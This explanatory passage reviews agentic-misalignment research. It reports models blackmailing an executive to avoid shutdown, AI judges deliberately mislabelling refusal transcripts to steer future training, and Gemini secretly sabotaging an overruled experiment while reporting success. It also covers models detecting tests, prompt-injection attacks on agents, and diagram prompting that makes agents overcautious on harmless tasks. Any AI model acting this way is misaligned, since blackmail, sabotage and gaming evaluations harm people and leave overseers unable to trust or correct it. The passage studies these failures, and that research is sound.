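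The threat-only column is odd in another way, because the researchers had removed the harmful option they had planted. Gemini 3.1 Pro must have found other ways to misbehave in about a third of runs, unless the model that graded the responses was too strict. Zhang and colleagues found that this grader sometimes treated neutral phrases as malicious, although it agreed well with a human expert overall.

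Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined almost every opportunity, even though its reasoning clearly identified what it could gain. That reasoning met all four conditions in 99.8% of responses.

### Why newer models decline

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs in the original experiment. In the 2026 sequel, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never did. The rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 1% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for GPT-5.5. The incentive in the scenario is the same as before, so something about the models has changed.

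In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the Claude 4 models went wrong because nearly all of their safety training was chat without tools. On this account, when the models were put in charge of a company's email, they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as they expected an AI in such a story to behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more in a related scenario when the AI in it wasn't called Claude. The name has no path to any outcome in the diagram, so an optimal policy can ignore it, just as it can ignore gender in the grade predictor. A model whose behaviour depends on the name is therefore not just pursuing the goal in its prompt.

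Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 on some 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations, but its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding the AI's ethical reasons to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives good advice, worked just as well and generalised better to other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A model's score on a well-known scenario can therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle an option it wasn't trained to refuse. GPT-5.4 may be another example. It misbehaved in 1% of runs or fewer in each of the sequel's three scenarios but in 12.5% of runs on AM-Bench's unfamiliar ones, though some of those involve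 milder harms.

### Changing one sentence

Removing a threat from a story changes many details at once. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cleaner test of incentives. A model judges a transcript in which another AI refuses an instruction, either to help cause distress in AI models or to help run mass surveillance. The model has to label the transcript as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label is always "non-compliant".

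```
label → accuracy
label → training data → behaviour of future models
```

In the standard version, the prompt states that developers will use non-compliant transcripts to train such behaviour out of future models. A judge that wants future models to keep refusing then has an incentive to label refusals as compliant. The reversed version differs only in that developers will train against compliant transcripts, so labelling refusals correctly protects them and the judge no longer has that incentive.

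Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls in the standard version and 16.7% in the reversed one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. In some of their written reasoning, the judges also gave the effect on training as their motive. Together, this is strong evidence that the behaviour of future models is something like a utility node for these models, which a diagram drawn from the task description would not have included. When no consequence was stated, Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of calls. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judges had mostly found a loophole, such as counting an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher instruction.

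Other companies' models had much less of this incentive, or none. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of calls in the standard version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1%. But Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, and all the refusals came from a Claude model. Transcripts about other issues might have led other judges to mislabel more calls.

The researchers also gave the judges a new action, declining to label, which let them avoid both the lie and the unwelcome training. The Claude judges mostly declined, as one would predict, and none gave the correct label. But Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. When the researchers instead used a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, and it gave no valid label in about three quarters of calls, usually on purpose.

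### Models that suspect a test

All of these scenarios are artificial. An inbox is unlikely to reveal both a 5 p.m. shutdown and a secret affair, and a model may detect the artificiality. If it does, the diagram it acts on has changed. The executive isn't real, so blackmail can't keep Alex in service, and the email can affect only the people who will grade it. A refusal under these conditions therefore doesn't distinguish a well-meaning model from one behaving well only to pass the test.

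Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all 100 blackmail runs in *From 8B to Frontier*, but each time it first identified the situation as a test or a manipulation. It also argued that self-preservation doesn't justify the harm, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the runs don't show what it would do if it believed the situation was real. OpenAI's interface hides the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so their records are even harder to interpret.

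Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a key file with one full of zeros and reporting that all had gone well. It said in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and models from other companies in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference.

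Counts like these miss suspicions that a model doesn't voice. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness significant and says the model doesn't always voice that awareness. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more voiced awareness than in earlier models. The problem therefore seems to be getting worse as models improve, and a low rate of voiced suspicion gives limited reassurance that a model didn't suspect a test.

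Researchers can at least change what a model believes about being watched. *From 8B to Frontier* told models in some runs that a compliance team would review their actions, and in others that no human would. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of the first set of runs and about 95% of the second. It may have blackmailed less in the first set to avoid detection, or because it took the mention of a compliance team as a hint to behave. Højmark and colleagues' method of contrasting beliefs might help separate these explanations.

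AM-Bench instead tries to make the scenarios less suspicious. Its agents learn of the threat indirectly, during routine work and without a deadline. This probably helps, but some agents may never notice the threat, and a diagram that includes it would then be wrong about what those agents know.

### Models that draw their own diagrams

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have an agent write down which consequences it takes into account before it acts, which an outside analyst would otherwise have to guess. The agent receives its task and a list of possible actions, and builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions based on the PyCID library. A checker rejects diagrams with loops or disconnected parts. The program then turns the diagram into text and adds it to the prompt, with an instruction to find the current step in the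 diagram and reason about how to act more safely and helpfully. After each step, the agent can revise the diagram based on what it has just seen.

In one test, a user asks a phone assistant to share the latest text message, which contains a verification code. With a conventional safety prompt, GPT-4o noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information but shared the code anyway. With a diagram that included "privacy violation" as a utility node, it asked for the user's consent first.

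Hahm and colleagues compared the method with each benchmark's own safety prompt or a similar one. With GPT-4o, the method raised the share of dangerous tasks refused from about 26% to 80% on phone tasks, from 31% to 47% on requests to run risky programs, and from about 74% to 87% on openly harmful requests. The last gain is smaller partly because a model can recognize openly harmful requests, such as one to trade illegal drugs, with little help.

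Revising the diagram made a large difference when the danger appeared only after the agent had started work, because an agent's first diagram, like an analyst's, covers only the consequences someone anticipated. For example, a user tells the assistant to follow a friend's suggestion, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. On the phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% of dangerous requests when it could update its diagram and 37% when it had to keep the first one. On the risky programs, where the danger was visible from the start, updating added only half a point.

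The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, although a cheaper model could draw the diagrams for the risky programs without reducing safety. The method also made some agents too cautious. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages.

A diagram also helped some models resist instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message or post. With a diagram, GPT-4o withstood 7 of 10 such attacks, up from 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood all 10, up from 7. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 0 to 1, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 3. The last two models sometimes copied the attacker's instructions into their own diagrams as new nodes, and the diagrams then aided the attack.

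The main comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from the causal structure, because the method also makes the agent think about harm for longer and prompts it again at every step. The diagrams also don't reveal the agent's actual goals. The agent is prompted to be safe and helpful, so it draws utility nodes for safety and helpfulness, much as Alex might draw one for American interests. A model with the goal of staying in service could leave that goal out of its diagram and still act on it.
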